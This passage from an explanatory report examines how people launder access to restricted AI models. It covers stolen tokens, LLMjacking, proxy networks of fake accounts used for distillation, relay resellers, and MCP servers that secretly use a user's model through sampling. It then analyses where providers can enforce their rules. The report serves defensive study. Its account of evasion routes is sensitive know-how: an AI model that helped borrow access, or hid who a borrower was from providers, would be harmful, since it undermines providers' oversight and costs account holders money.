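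These figures count access that thieves could have used, whether or not they did. Okta, which sells login security, concluded that most of the infected computers held AI-related session tokens. But that conclusion depends on counting Google's tokens, which were on 4,144 of the computers and work for all of Google's services, not just its AI.

### A subscriber's missing allowance

*Claude kullanıcılarının tokenları izinsiz tüketiliyor* (roughly "Claude users' tokens are being used without permission"; Küstür, 2026) describes the case of Grant De Swardt, an AI consultant in East Sussex with a $200-a-month Claude subscription. On August 4 he noticed his usage rising, although he wasn't working that day. The next day he turned off everything connected to Claude, but his usage still rose, at one point from 45% to 55% of his limit. He asked Anthropic for an itemised list of what had used his allowance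 but didn't get one. Anthropic suspended the account, cancelled its sessions and tokens, and refunded £44.49.

Anthropic later found part of the cause. Сизов (2026), in *Хакери крадуть токени Claude у передплатників* (roughly "Hackers steal Claude tokens from subscribers"), reports that De Swardt told TechCrunch someone had used a compromised session key to create OAuth tokens for Claude Code. An apparently unauthorised third-party service had then probably used his account to handle other people's activity.

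If that is right, strangers were running prompts on a real subscriber's plan. Nobody has publicly identified them, so it is unclear whether this was capability laundering.

Even with its own records, Anthropic couldn't determine how the service had got access. It told De Swardt that the evidence was consistent with either someone taking his session data without his knowledge or the account being connected to an outside service. The second would not necessarily be theft, since a person might connect a service for one purpose without knowing that it would also run other customers' work.

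Other subscribers replied to De Swardt's post on Reddit with similar complaints. One said that their account had upgraded itself, charged their card and gone from 0% to 100% usage without their touching it. These cases remain unexplained. Stolen sessions could explain some of them, but so could a forgotten automated task or an error in how Anthropic counted usage.

### Attacks on someone else's bill

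The security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024 for the use of stolen cloud credentials to run models at the victim's expense. In the case it described, the intruders targeted Claude models hosted by a cloud company. Sysdig estimated that, in the worst case, such an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day.

*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill in April for usage he had not authorised, and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud.

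Microsoft's case against a network it calls Storm-2139 is a clearer example of laundering. Microsoft sued in December 2024 and in February 2025 named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said the network had collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The network then allegedly resold the access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities, which Microsoft's rules forbid. The service's filters still applied to people using stolen credentials, but Microsoft alleged that the network had also altered what the services would do.

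Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more recent cases, from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a French-speaking hacktivist searched publicly available software packages for exposed API keys and ran a month-long campaign entirely on the keys they found. The targets included European political parties and media organisations. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, including records of people's political opinions. The hacktivist's software switched between keys, so the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

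In another case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI keys from several of the companies they broke into. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Anthropic points out that an attacker can sell a stolen key, use it to get free computing, and use it to hide their identity, because the activity appears under the owner's name. Hiding their identity matters most for laundering, because Anthropic would have banned these attackers if it had known who they were, and using someone else's name delays the ban.

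### Mythos through a contractor

Attackers have also targeted models that providers restrict to selected customers. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing API keys for several providers, and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model, and all of them failed.

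On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg reported that another group, members of a private online forum, had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the login of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) adds that the group exploited accounts and API keys that authorised contractors shared. If several people were already using the same account, Anthropic's records would have been less useful for identifying an intruder.

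The evidence is fairly good for a case that relies on an unnamed source. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and said nothing indicated the activity had spread beyond the vendor. Fortune (2026) described the group as a handful of users.

The group's purpose is less certain. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity, but the reports included no independent record of its prompts. Anthropic's statement suggests that the company learned of the access from outside rather than from its own monitoring.

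Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so this was capability laundering regardless of what the members did with the model. It is less clear whether it was theft, because the contractor's employee apparently shared their own access willingly, though neither the contractor nor Anthropic had agreed to it.

### Distillation through fake accounts

The largest documented cases involve distillation by Chinese AI companies. These companies used proxy services, which open many accounts under false identities and pass other people's requests through them, so they mostly did not need real customers' accounts. The proxy service controls the fake accounts, and the AI company borrows them.

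In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, one proxy network ran over 20,000 accounts at once, replaced accounts that Anthropic banned, and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

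Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. SecurityBrief UK reported that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven companies. The largest was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Alibaba's requests made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, and Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models.

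The daily averages below are calculated from Anthropic's figures. They are rough because the calculation treats every account as active throughout the period and the requests as evenly spread.

| Company | Requests or exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction over 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
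| Xiaomi, over 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, customer requests over 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

An account that sends six requests a day is harder to notice than one that sends 860, because six a day is ordinary use. Anthropic still found Moonshot's campaign. It looks for signs in account metadata that connect accounts to the same proxy network, then tries to identify the company behind them. It also uses classifiers to recognise prompts designed for distillation.

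Fake accounts leave traces that investigators can find. One of Alibaba's two pools, for example, used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies that disguised where requests came from.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but outsiders can't check them because the evidence is in its own logs. The company also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models. The exchange counts measure how much the companies collected, but not how much their models improved as a result.

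#### Users who received Claude without asking for it

Moonshot and DeepSeek also sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude, according to Anthropic. Moonshot showed Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded camera footage of one person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic would presumably have refused to serve this customer, so this was probably laundering, even though the customer may not have known that Claude was involved.

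### The resale market

Anyone can buy indirect access to a frontier model from a reseller, often called a relay. Some relays are legitimate businesses that have the provider's permission. Others resell access they get through stolen keys, fake accounts or free credits, and buyers usually can't tell which kind of relay they are using.

Poison Claude, which Kirk investigated for the login company Okta, is one service with a known source of supply. It sold cheap access to Claude models by collecting the $100 credits that Amazon's cloud service gives to new customers. Customers paid in cryptocurrency and got a key for Poison Claude's own interface, which passed their prompts on to Claude. The operators accidentally exposed a page showing nearly 900 active users, whom outsiders would otherwise have had little way to count.

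Fake sign-ups can be heavily automated. In one month, Okta recorded more than 105,000 attempts to register at an AI video company from 251 network addresses. Kirk thinks people in China very probably use such methods to get around regional restrictions, but sign-up records can't show who eventually used the accounts.

#### Software for turning chat sites into programming interfaces

Hou and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for software that repackages free model access and found 513 projects. DeepSeek's website was the most common source, used by 105 projects. Google's Gemini website was a source for 86, and ChatGPT's for 37. The researchers traced 1,588 routes that a request could take through the software to a model, and 304 of these could choose or rotate between accounts.

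Most of the projects (93%) were created in 2026, which suggests rapid growth. But 283 contain code older than the project itself, so many are probably copies. Half had at most one star, GitHub's version of a bookmark. The study is good evidence that the tools are easy to find, but it did not measure how many people use them or how many requests those people send.

In April 2026, the maintainer of a project for DeepSeek's website raised concerns that operators were registering accounts in bulk and using the project's software to relay other people's requests.

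#### Do buyers get the model they pay for?

Reselling access to a frontier model launders its capabilities only if the buyer gets that model. *Real Money, Fake Models* tested 24 model endpoints from three unofficial services by comparing their answers with known patterns for each model. Eleven failed this test, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official interface and about 37% through the unofficial ones.

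Researchers are among the buyers. *Real Money, Fake Models* identified 17 unofficial services used in 187 academic papers, many by authors at institutions in China and other regions where providers restrict access. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the more recent models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 at 20 relays. They chose factual questions that the official model answered correctly and cheaper models tended to get wrong, and compared each relay's accuracy with that of the official service. Accuracy differed noticeably for at least one model at seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten that charged official prices or more. With so few relays, the gap between the groups could be due to chance.

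A difference doesn't prove that a relay swapped the model, because changed instructions or saved answers could have the same effect. A relay that passes may still be using stolen access, since Wu and colleagues could not see which accounts it used. They also tested only English-language relays that accepted cards or PayPal, so they probably missed much of the market serving regions that providers exclude.

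Five relays also appeared to overcount input tokens, reporting between 4,200 and 60,000 more than the official service did for identical requests. The researchers could check the account balance at one of the five, and that relay had charged for the extra tokens.

These results suggest that resellers supply less frontier capability than they advertise. Someone in an excluded region who pays for Claude and gets a cheaper model loses money without obtaining anything Anthropic withheld.

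### Consent to something else

In several cases, someone used people's access or conversations for a purpose other than the one they had agreed to. The restaurant chain Chipotle, for example, put a customer-service chatbot on its website. Hou and colleagues describe a project called Chipotlai Max that turned the chatbot into a model for coding tools. Chipotle had agreed to let visitors ask about its food, but it or its supplier would have paid for the answers to programming questions. Most such use is probably not laundering, because a programmer could generally get similar help directly from a provider.

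Anthropic described a criminal group that advertised cheap Claude access but sent customers' requests to a different model. The software that customers installed also stole their real Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. Customers had agreed to install the software and use a cheap service, but not to let other people use their accounts.

Another case is closer to the hypothetical writing tool from the first section. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those people had used Claude through outside apps or routing services, which logged the conversations and sold them. The users presumably wanted help with their own work, but Claude's answers became training material for a company that Anthropic does not serve.

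SenseTime did not have to write the prompts or control an account. However, Anthropic does not say whether the apps used their customers' accounts or their own. If the apps used their own, the misuse was reselling the answers, and no user had lent any access.

MiniMax reportedly set up a proxy service through a shell company that did not disclose its connection to MiniMax. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and none from China. Anthropic infers from this that MiniMax created the service to collect users' exchanges with the models for training, although the choice of models could also reflect what customers wanted to buy.

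### Has anyone misused MCP or subscription sharing in this way?

None of the cases above is a confirmed example of an app using MCP sampling or OpenAI's subscription sharing to get around a provider's rules. Unit 42's hidden story was a lab demonstration. The many people who ran OpenClaw on Claude subscriptions were mostly using their own access for their own tasks.

De Swardt's case comes closest. His allowance was drained using OAuth tokens for Claude Code, the kind Anthropic's own sign-in system issues. But the tokens were created with a compromised session key, and Anthropic could not determine whether he had ever connected the outside service himself.

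The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Subscription sharing is only about two months old, and providers might not have recognised a case. OpenAI could probably spot a partner app with unusually heavy use, but probably not one that quietly sold the answers it received. With sampling, a provider's logs could contain the borrower's prompts with nothing to show that they came from a server.

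The known cases were discovered through signs that someone borrowing access carefully would avoid leaving. De Swardt noticed his allowance draining, but he might have missed five extra prompts a day. Poison Claude's operators exposed their own user count. Anthropic traced proxy networks by linking accounts, and it would find fewer links between accounts belonging to unrelated people.

Another, simpler explanation is that attackers had easier options. An app has to attract real users before it can use their access, while a proxy service can open thousands of accounts by itself. If each user unknowingly contributed five requests a day, an app would need about 600,000 daily users to match Alibaba's busiest day, but only about 6,000 to match the rate at which Moonshot relayed its customers' requests.

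## Can a provider stop its users from lending their access?

Suppose Alice has a Claude account and Anthropic would refuse to give Bob one. Bob phones Alice and reads out a question. Alice types it into Claude and reads the answer back to him. Bob has used Claude without having Alice's password or tokens, and Anthropic's records show only that Alice asked a question.

Cases like this suggest that nobody can fully enforce a ban on delegation. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that works on digital identity, says in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that people who can't share a credential "can always proxy requests", meaning they can log in themselves and act for someone else.

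### What the argument assumes

The argument needs four things to be true:

- Alice can get the answer herself.
- Alice and Bob can exchange messages that the provider doesn't see.
- The provider can't tell Bob's question from one of Alice's own.
- Alice is willing to pass messages on, or runs software that does it for her.

If all four hold, Bob can get any answer that Alice can. But a model provider can do something about each of them.

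Alice can't get every answer herself, because Claude can refuse her requests even though she has access. A file server typically checks only whether a user may open a file. Bob gains most from going through Alice when she has a vetted account, or when the provider objects to who he is rather than to what he asks.

It is hard to stop two people with phones from exchanging private messages, but easier to stop programs from doing so, for instance with the network controls that Anthropic requires for Red Team Access. Even with those controls, an employee could read an answer and repeat it to a friend.

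Whether the provider can recognise Bob's questions depends largely on how many he asks. One a week will go unnoticed among Alice's own, but thousands a day would stand out on her account. If Bob spread them over many accounts, detectors like Khilar's might still connect them.

Alice's willingness to lend her access depends on what she could lose, which might be her account or, if the lender is a security firm, the vetted status it needs for its work. The threat of such a loss doesn't deter the writing tool's visitors, who don't know they are lending access.

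A provider therefore can't stop all lending, but Bob still has no guarantee of getting a million answers, or of getting any next month.

### Why controlling credentials is not enough

In computer security, a capability is a token that both identifies a resource and lets its holder use it. (In "capability laundering", the word refers to what a model can do.) Critics often claimed that systems built on such tokens could not stop permissions from spreading. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) rejected this claim in *Capability Myths Demolished* and blamed it partly on a misleading comparison with keys.

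In most capability systems, a program can pass a permission to another program only if the two are already connected, and the system controls those connections. If Alice's program holds a permission, a designer can keep it from Bob's program by leaving no path from hers to his. Nobody could contain a permission that people can copy and give to anyone.

An API key is much like a physical key, because Alice can lend it by pasting a string of characters into an email. A provider can make lending harder by issuing credentials that expire quickly or, under newer token standards, work only for one app or device.

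These measures would not have stopped the phone call. An older dispute about capability systems helps explain why. In 1984 W. E. Boebert argued that a program could write one of its permissions into an ordinary file, where another program could read it and use it to leak secrets. Miller and colleagues replied that nearly all capability systems handle permissions and data separately, so a program that can read a file can't necessarily obtain a permission from it. With model access, however, Bob needs only the model's answer, which is data. To stop him by this method, the provider would have to control where Alice sends ordinary text.

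The same paper describes a way to take back access. Alice gives Bob a program that forwards his requests to a service, and she can switch it off. If Bob passes the program on to Ted, switching it off cuts off both of them. Similarly, when a provider closes Alice's account, everyone who was relaying requests through her loses access, although they keep the answers they already have.

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* also criticised earlier impossibility proofs for considering only how a system arranges access. The relay argument has a similar gap if it assumes that the provider can only grant or deny Alice access. The provider's software can also slow down her requests, compare them with other people's, or answer some and refuse others.

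### Lampson's confinement problem

A provider trying to control where its answers go would face a problem similar to one Lampson (1973) studied in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer wants to run someone else's program on private data, such as a tax return, without letting the program pass the data to that person. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

The program can leak data in many ways. It could save the data in a file that its owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could hide information in the bill, since the owner gets a copy. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program could read the changes in speed as a signal. Lampson called this last route a covert channel, because the system's designers never intended it to carry information.

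The simplest defence is to forbid the program to call any other program, but Lampson considered this "quite impractical". He proposed instead that the customer trust or confine every program that the confined program calls. The customer would also determine what went into routes such as the bill. Closing covert channels could take substantial resources, so a customer who could accept some leakage might prefer to limit how much information those channels can carry. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that closing covert channels would slow a system down unreasonably, while closing the other routes would take few resources.

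A model provider has a harder task because it would have to confine people as well as programs, and because it deliberately sends Alice the text she pays for. Lampson thought that a suitably restricted bill might leak only a few bits or tens of bits, far less than a single 600-token answer contains.

His rules are more useful for software. Suppose a security firm runs a host on a closed network to keep Claude's answers inside. Under Lampson's rule, the firm must also trust or confine every MCP server the host calls. A single museum tool with an open internet connection could let the answers out.

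A rate limit resembles Lampson's less demanding option, because it allows some lending but limits the amount. It works best against a borrower who needs many answers and has few lenders, but is weak against someone who needs only one working exploit.

### The compiler and the billing file

The relay argument assumes that Alice knowingly lends her access or has agreed to let software lend it. But a program can also lend access because someone has misused its authority. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told what he called a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

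Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a file in its own directory. To allow this, Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file where the compiler would write debugging information.

The same directory contained Tymshare's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user gave BILL as the name of the debugging file. The compiler had permission to write in that directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

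The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission over the directory, and couldn't specify which one to use. Hardy therefore called it a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

A list of forbidden names would have been a poor solution, because BILL was not the only sensitive file and someone would have had to keep the list up to date. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to have the user give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without permission to write to BILL would have no such capability for that file.

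### A willing lender is not confused

MCP sampling can create the same problem:

| Tymshare | MCP sampling |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The host |
| The user who names the output file | The server that writes the prompt |
| The compiler's permission over its directory | The host's use of the account holder's model access |
| The overwritten billing records | The account holder's spent allowance |

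Unit 42's hidden story fits this comparison well, because the host spent the user's allowance on text that only the server had requested.

Hardy's account also suggests two remedies. The host could label each prompt to show the provider whose it is, much as the compiler could choose an authority. A host with ten servers would need eleven labels, one for each server and one for the user. The server could instead supply its own permission, such as an API key, and get no answer without one.

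But the comparison fails when the account holder lends access knowingly. If Alice reads the museum tool's prompt, understands who wrote it and approves it, the host is using her access as she wishes. She may be breaking the provider's terms, but nobody has confused the host. Capabilities wouldn't prevent this, because they are designed to let people delegate permissions deliberately. Whether Alice's consent should be enough is a separate question, which also arises in court cases and in the rules on open banking.

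In an intermediate case, Alice might approve the prompt without knowing the fact that matters most to Anthropic, which is that the tool belongs to a company it excludes. The host would still be following her instructions.

### MCP's rule against passing on tokens

*Security Best Practices*, part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation, uses "confused deputy" for a narrower problem. Some MCP servers connect many client apps to an outside service and use one shared identifier for all of them. If a user has already approved that identifier, the outside service may not ask again when a malicious client requests access. The document therefore requires these servers to get the user's consent separately for each client, and to show the client's name and the access it requests.

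A related rule in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires servers to reject access tokens that were not meant for them and forbids them to pass a client's token on to another service. If the museum tool receives a token when Alice signs in, it may not forward that token to a ticket seller. It needs a separate one for the seller's service.

A forwarded token can bypass rate limits and monitoring that depend on the token's intended recipient. It can also make the receiving service's logs show the wrong source, which makes incidents harder to investigate. Borrowed model access causes very similar problems for a provider.

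The rule doesn't prevent sampling, however. The host keeps the credential and uses it with the provider that issued it, while the server sends and receives only text. As with the phone call, a third party can get the model's answer without getting the credential.

### DelegaTEE: lending an account without trusting the borrower

Lending a password requires trust, because the borrower can usually do anything the owner can. *DelegaTEE* (Matetic, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) showed how to lend access with much less risk, without the service's cooperation. The system uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents secret even from the computer's operating system. The environment can also prove to someone elsewhere which program it is running.

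The owner checks this proof, then sends the protected program a password and a set of limits. The borrower sends requests to the program, which checks them against the limits, logs in to the service and returns the results. The borrower never sees the password. In one version, the program runs on the borrower's computer, and in the other a central broker runs it for many people.

Matetic and colleagues built prototypes for email, PayPal, credit cards, online banking, and websites that require a login. The owner of an email account could let an assistant read and answer only messages about a certain conference, but not delete anything. For payments, the owner could limit the amount and the merchants. The researchers also proposed a signed log of every request and response, so that an owner could later prove what a borrower had done.

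The researchers tested the system with Gmail and made a real purchase through PayPal, but they didn't complete a payment with the card prototype. The table shows average times from their speed tests, including payments in PayPal's test environment.

| Task | Direct | Through DelegaTEE |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch an email inbox | 1.12 seconds | 1.45 seconds |
| Make a PayPal payment | 25.9 seconds | 27.0 seconds |
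| Load a 2.6 KB web page | 0.005 seconds | 0.064 seconds |
| Load a 15.7 MB web page | 0.203 seconds | 0.432 seconds |

Most people would barely notice these delays. The PayPal times also varied by several seconds from one payment to the next, so the difference between the averages means little. The system could serve around 100 people at once on ordinary consumer hardware.

The researchers wanted to make it hard for a service to tell the borrower from the owner, but acknowledged that this wouldn't always be possible. If an American owner rented a PayPal account to someone in Nigeria, PayPal might notice the unusual location and block the payment. The system couldn't handle some confirmation steps, such as a phone call to the owner. Every service also needed its own software, which someone would have to update whenever the service changed. The security analysis didn't cover side-channel attacks,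 which extract secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes.

Model access may be easier to lend than a PayPal account. Matetic and colleagues wrote that their system could work with almost all services if those services shared a common set of commands, but they doubted that operators would agree to this. Model providers already offer programming interfaces similar enough for LiteLLM to call many models the same way. An account owner could presumably allow a stranger twenty prompts a day and block any about hacking, to reduce the risk of a ban.

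No documented misuse of AI accounts is known to have relied on secure hardware. DelegaTEE still matters to the relay argument because it makes lending safer for the lender, so more people might be willing to lend.

The researchers expected services to respond by banning the people who run resale markets, selling the same thing themselves, or both. Online game companies, for example, had opened their own shops for virtual goods players were already trading. OpenAI's subscription sharing resembles the second response because it offers an approved version of something users and developers were already doing.

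### Horton: permit lending and record the borrower

Allowing some lending can also give a provider better records. The Decentralized Identity Foundation argues that people who can't delegate a small part of their access may hand over a credential that gives much more. Several parties then use the same credential, and nobody can tell who did what. Slow approval can have the same effect. In one of the foundation's examples, Bob needs the owner's permission to share a file with Carol. If the owner is away, Bob will probably give Carol his login.

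In 2007, Miller, Donnelley and Karp, in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, presented a protocol called Horton for delegating access and responsibility together. If Alice is the account holder, Bob makes the museum tool and Carol is the provider, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Alice asks Carol to create a connection for Bob.
2. Carol creates one, labels it with Bob's identity and seals it so that only Bob can open it.
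3. Alice passes the sealed connection to Bob.
4. Bob opens it through an exchange that confirms it came from Carol.
5. Carol records requests on this connection as Bob's, and can close it without closing Alice's.

The seal stops Alice from using Bob's connection herself and leaving him with the blame. The exchange in step 4 stops her from giving Bob a fake connection so that he blames Carol for bad service. The researchers published working versions in two programming languages but reported no tests of speed or of how people would use them.

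Alice doesn't have to use Horton. She can still pass on Bob's requests as her own, but Carol will then hold her responsible for them. This gives an honest lender a good reason to register the borrower. If Anthropic knew which prompts had come from the museum tool, for instance, it could block the tool and leave Alice's account open.

Subscription sharing already does something similar for partner apps. Apps that reuse Codex's identifier are more like Alice passing off Bob's requests as her own. Some of their developers might prefer their own identifier if OpenAI made one easy to get.

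### Borrowers who would rather not be recorded

The recipe site has little to lose by identifying itself, but a company that Anthropic excludes would be refused if the record were honest. That company would prefer Alice to relay its requests without naming it, and she might agree if it paid her enough or if she didn't know whom she was helping.

The company could also register under another name. Horton can show that the same identity made a series of requests, but not who is behind that identity. Miller, Donnelley and Karp acknowledge that Bob may be a pseudonym for Alice. If so, Alice could return with a new connection after Carol closes Bob's.

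*Question about a capability pattern* (Karp, 2022) raises a similar problem about a manager who leaves a company. The company would have to revoke the manager's access and any access the manager had given others, in case one of the recipients was a "sock puppet", a false identity the manager controlled. But this could disrupt the work of the manager's real staff. A provider that removed a dishonest partner app would likewise cut off the app's honest users.

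Responsibility tracking therefore needs some check on the borrower's identity and, if the borrower is a company, on who owns it. The check would make false identities harder to use, but it would not stop a borrower who never registers.

Tracking could still help indirectly. If most honest apps identified themselves, a provider could spend more time investigating unlabelled traffic that appeared to come from an app. Tracking would not reveal Bob's phone calls to Alice, because her typing would look like any other user's.

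A record also comes too late for some kinds of harm. Miller, Donnelley and Karp say that blaming people afterwards works well only if the system first limits them to repairable damage. Their example is a wiki, where an editor can restore a vandalised page and suspend the vandal. A provider can suspend Bob too, but it can't take back an exploit he has already read.

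## Where along the chain can a provider's rules be enforced?

A rule about who may use a model only has an effect if someone can check requests against it and stop those that break it. The place where this happens is an enforcement point. NIST's *Glossary*, part of a security guide from the US standards agency, distinguishes a policy decision point, which determines whether the rules allow a request, from a policy enforcement point, which carries out the decision. The two can be far apart: a provider could decide that a certain tool may not use its models, and a chat client on a user's laptop could block the tool's prompts.

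NIST also lists a policy information point, which supplies the facts that a decision requires. Most of the trouble with borrowed access arises here, because a provider can refuse any request that reaches its model but may not know that the request came from a company it excludes. The parties who could tell it are further back along the chain.

### Vetting the company behind the tool

The first chance to stop a borrower comes before any user connects to it. A provider that selects partners, or a directory that lists tools, can ask for company records and find out who owns the business, which later checks are less well placed to do. But reviews take time, and a hobbyist with a useful tool may not bother to apply.

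A review can also go out of date without the company changing hands. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, describe a "rug pull", in which a tool behaves well until people trust it and then turns malicious. A directory that examines the tool's description and interface at submission can't detect this, so the host has to watch what the tool does later.

Many MCP servers reach users without any review. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides and found that 73% told users to run code directly from GitHub without checking it for tampering. Their proposed MCP extension, ATTESTMCP, would give each server a certificate listing the features it may use. Companies such as Anthropic and Cursor would issue the certificates and could cancel one within four hours in an emergency. A commercial server would qualify by showing that it controls its web domain. This would link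 the server to a website but not reveal who owns the website, and an excluded firm can also register a domain.

A provider can also impose duties on third parties by contract. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, tells them to make sure that people OpenAI has blocked can't open a new account in the developer's app. Developers have a reason to comply because they can lose their own access after repeated violations. But the maker of an MCP server that relies on sampling may have no agreement with the provider and no access for the provider to revoke.

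### What the user can check on a consent screen

A consent screen shows the user which app is requesting access and what permissions it would have, which helps people avoid apps they don't trust. It does little to enforce a provider's rule on company ownership, because the user usually doesn't know who owns the app.

*AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for AI agents, describes CIBA, a design that makes consent harder to fake. The agent contacts the service that signs the user in, and that service sends an approval request to a device the user registered earlier, such as a phone. The agent gets a token only if the user approves. A dishonest app therefore can't show the user a false description and click "yes" itself, but the user still has to judge whether the app deserves access.

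Extra questions also get in the way of work. Maloyan and Namiot measured this for a related problem, attacks in which one MCP server misuses another:

| Passing data between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always allowed | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User decides each time | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

The middle row assumes that users read every question carefully. Maloyan and Namiot warn that people may get into the habit of clicking "Allow", which would let more attacks succeed.

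### What a host knows

*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes the host as MCP's policy enforcement point because it intercepts each tool request and can ask the user for approval. The paper adds that this approval is often the only line of defence.

The host has access to more information about a single request than any other part of the chain. It has the user's input and can identify which server wrote a prompt and which will receive the answer. It can block a server, limit the server's requests or display the server's prompts differently from the user's. But the host's developer has to build in these controls, and that developer often isn't the provider. Host developers also want their users to have plenty of working tools, so they have little reason to block a popular one.

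#### Tagging prompts with their origin

ATTESTMCP would require every sampling request to carry a tag showing which server sent it. Each message would also include the time, a one-time number and a code computed from the message with a secret key. The host would reject a message that was out of date, reused an earlier number or had the wrong code.

Maloyan and Namiot repeated their experiments with ATTESTMCP in place. The success rate of sampling attacks fell from 67.2% to 11.3%, and the rate for all attacks fell from 52.8% to 12.4%. ATTESTMCP added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message when the host had to check a new certificate and 2.4 milliseconds when it had already checked it. Users wouldn't notice, since a model typically takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond.

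ATTESTMCP combines the tags with certificates, message codes and limits on passing data between servers, so it is unclear how much the tags contributed. Attacks by one server on another succeeded 8.7% of the time under ATTESTMCP. The table gives the same rate for never passing data between servers, which is puzzling because the paper describes ATTESTMCP as letting the user decide whether to pass it. The researchers didn't test attackers who tried to get around the new defences.

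The bigger limitation for a provider is that ATTESTMCP covers messages between servers and hosts, and has no step in which the host forwards the tag with the prompt. A provider that wanted the tags would have to add a field for them to its API and persuade hosts to fill it in. It could trust the field in its own apps, but an independent host could leave it blank or enter a false name.

#### Where existing MCP defences are thin

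Rostamzadeh and colleagues sorted 49 attacks on MCP systems by the earliest layer that could stop each one, then worked out which of them each of 13 existing defences could address. The table gives the best result for any single defence at each layer.

| Layer | Highest coverage | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tool directories and software supply | 100% | ToolHive |
| MCP server | 50% | MCP Guardian, ToolHive |
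| Network connection | 50% | MCP-Gateway |
| Model provider | 44% | MCIP-Guardian, MCP-Guard |
| Host | 38% | MCP-Gateway |
| Client (the host's connection software) | 36% | MCP Guardian, MCP-Defender, AIM-MCP |

The host figure amounts to five of 13 attacks. One of the 13 is "sampling abuse", in which a server secretly uses the user's model to produce text for itself. The network figure looks better than it is, because ten of the 13 defences covered none of those attacks. (The paper's text says that only MCP-Gateway covered any, but its own table gives two others 25%.)

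"Coverage" here means that a defence is in a position to detect, block or limit an attack. The researchers didn't measure how often it would succeed, so real protection could be considerably lower. Their list of 49 attacks also leaves out users who knowingly let an excluded company send prompts, so the provider would still have to handle that case even if a set of tools covered the whole list.

### Company gateways and administrators

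Employers can add their own enforcement point by routing staff traffic through a gateway. Some gateways, including MCP-Gateway, sit between the host and its MCP servers, where they can block a tool for the whole company. Others sit between apps and model providers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes one that can send OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta an identifier linking a request to one of an app's users without naming the person.

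Administrators can also use OpenAI's settings to allow or deny individual outside applications that use ChatGPT sign-in. Sign-in is on by default for organisations that have never set a policy, so employees largely decide which applications to use unless an administrator steps in. For plugins, OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that installing a plugin and giving its apps access are controlled separately.

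Spending limits are less precise. OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes monthly per-person limits that an administrator can set for the whole workspace, a group or an individual. Someone who reaches the limit can't start more work, but a task already running may finish slightly over it. Usage alerts only send a notification.

These limits apply to each person rather than each app, so they miss a tool that uses a little of each employee's allowance. A gateway that recorded usage by tool would catch this.

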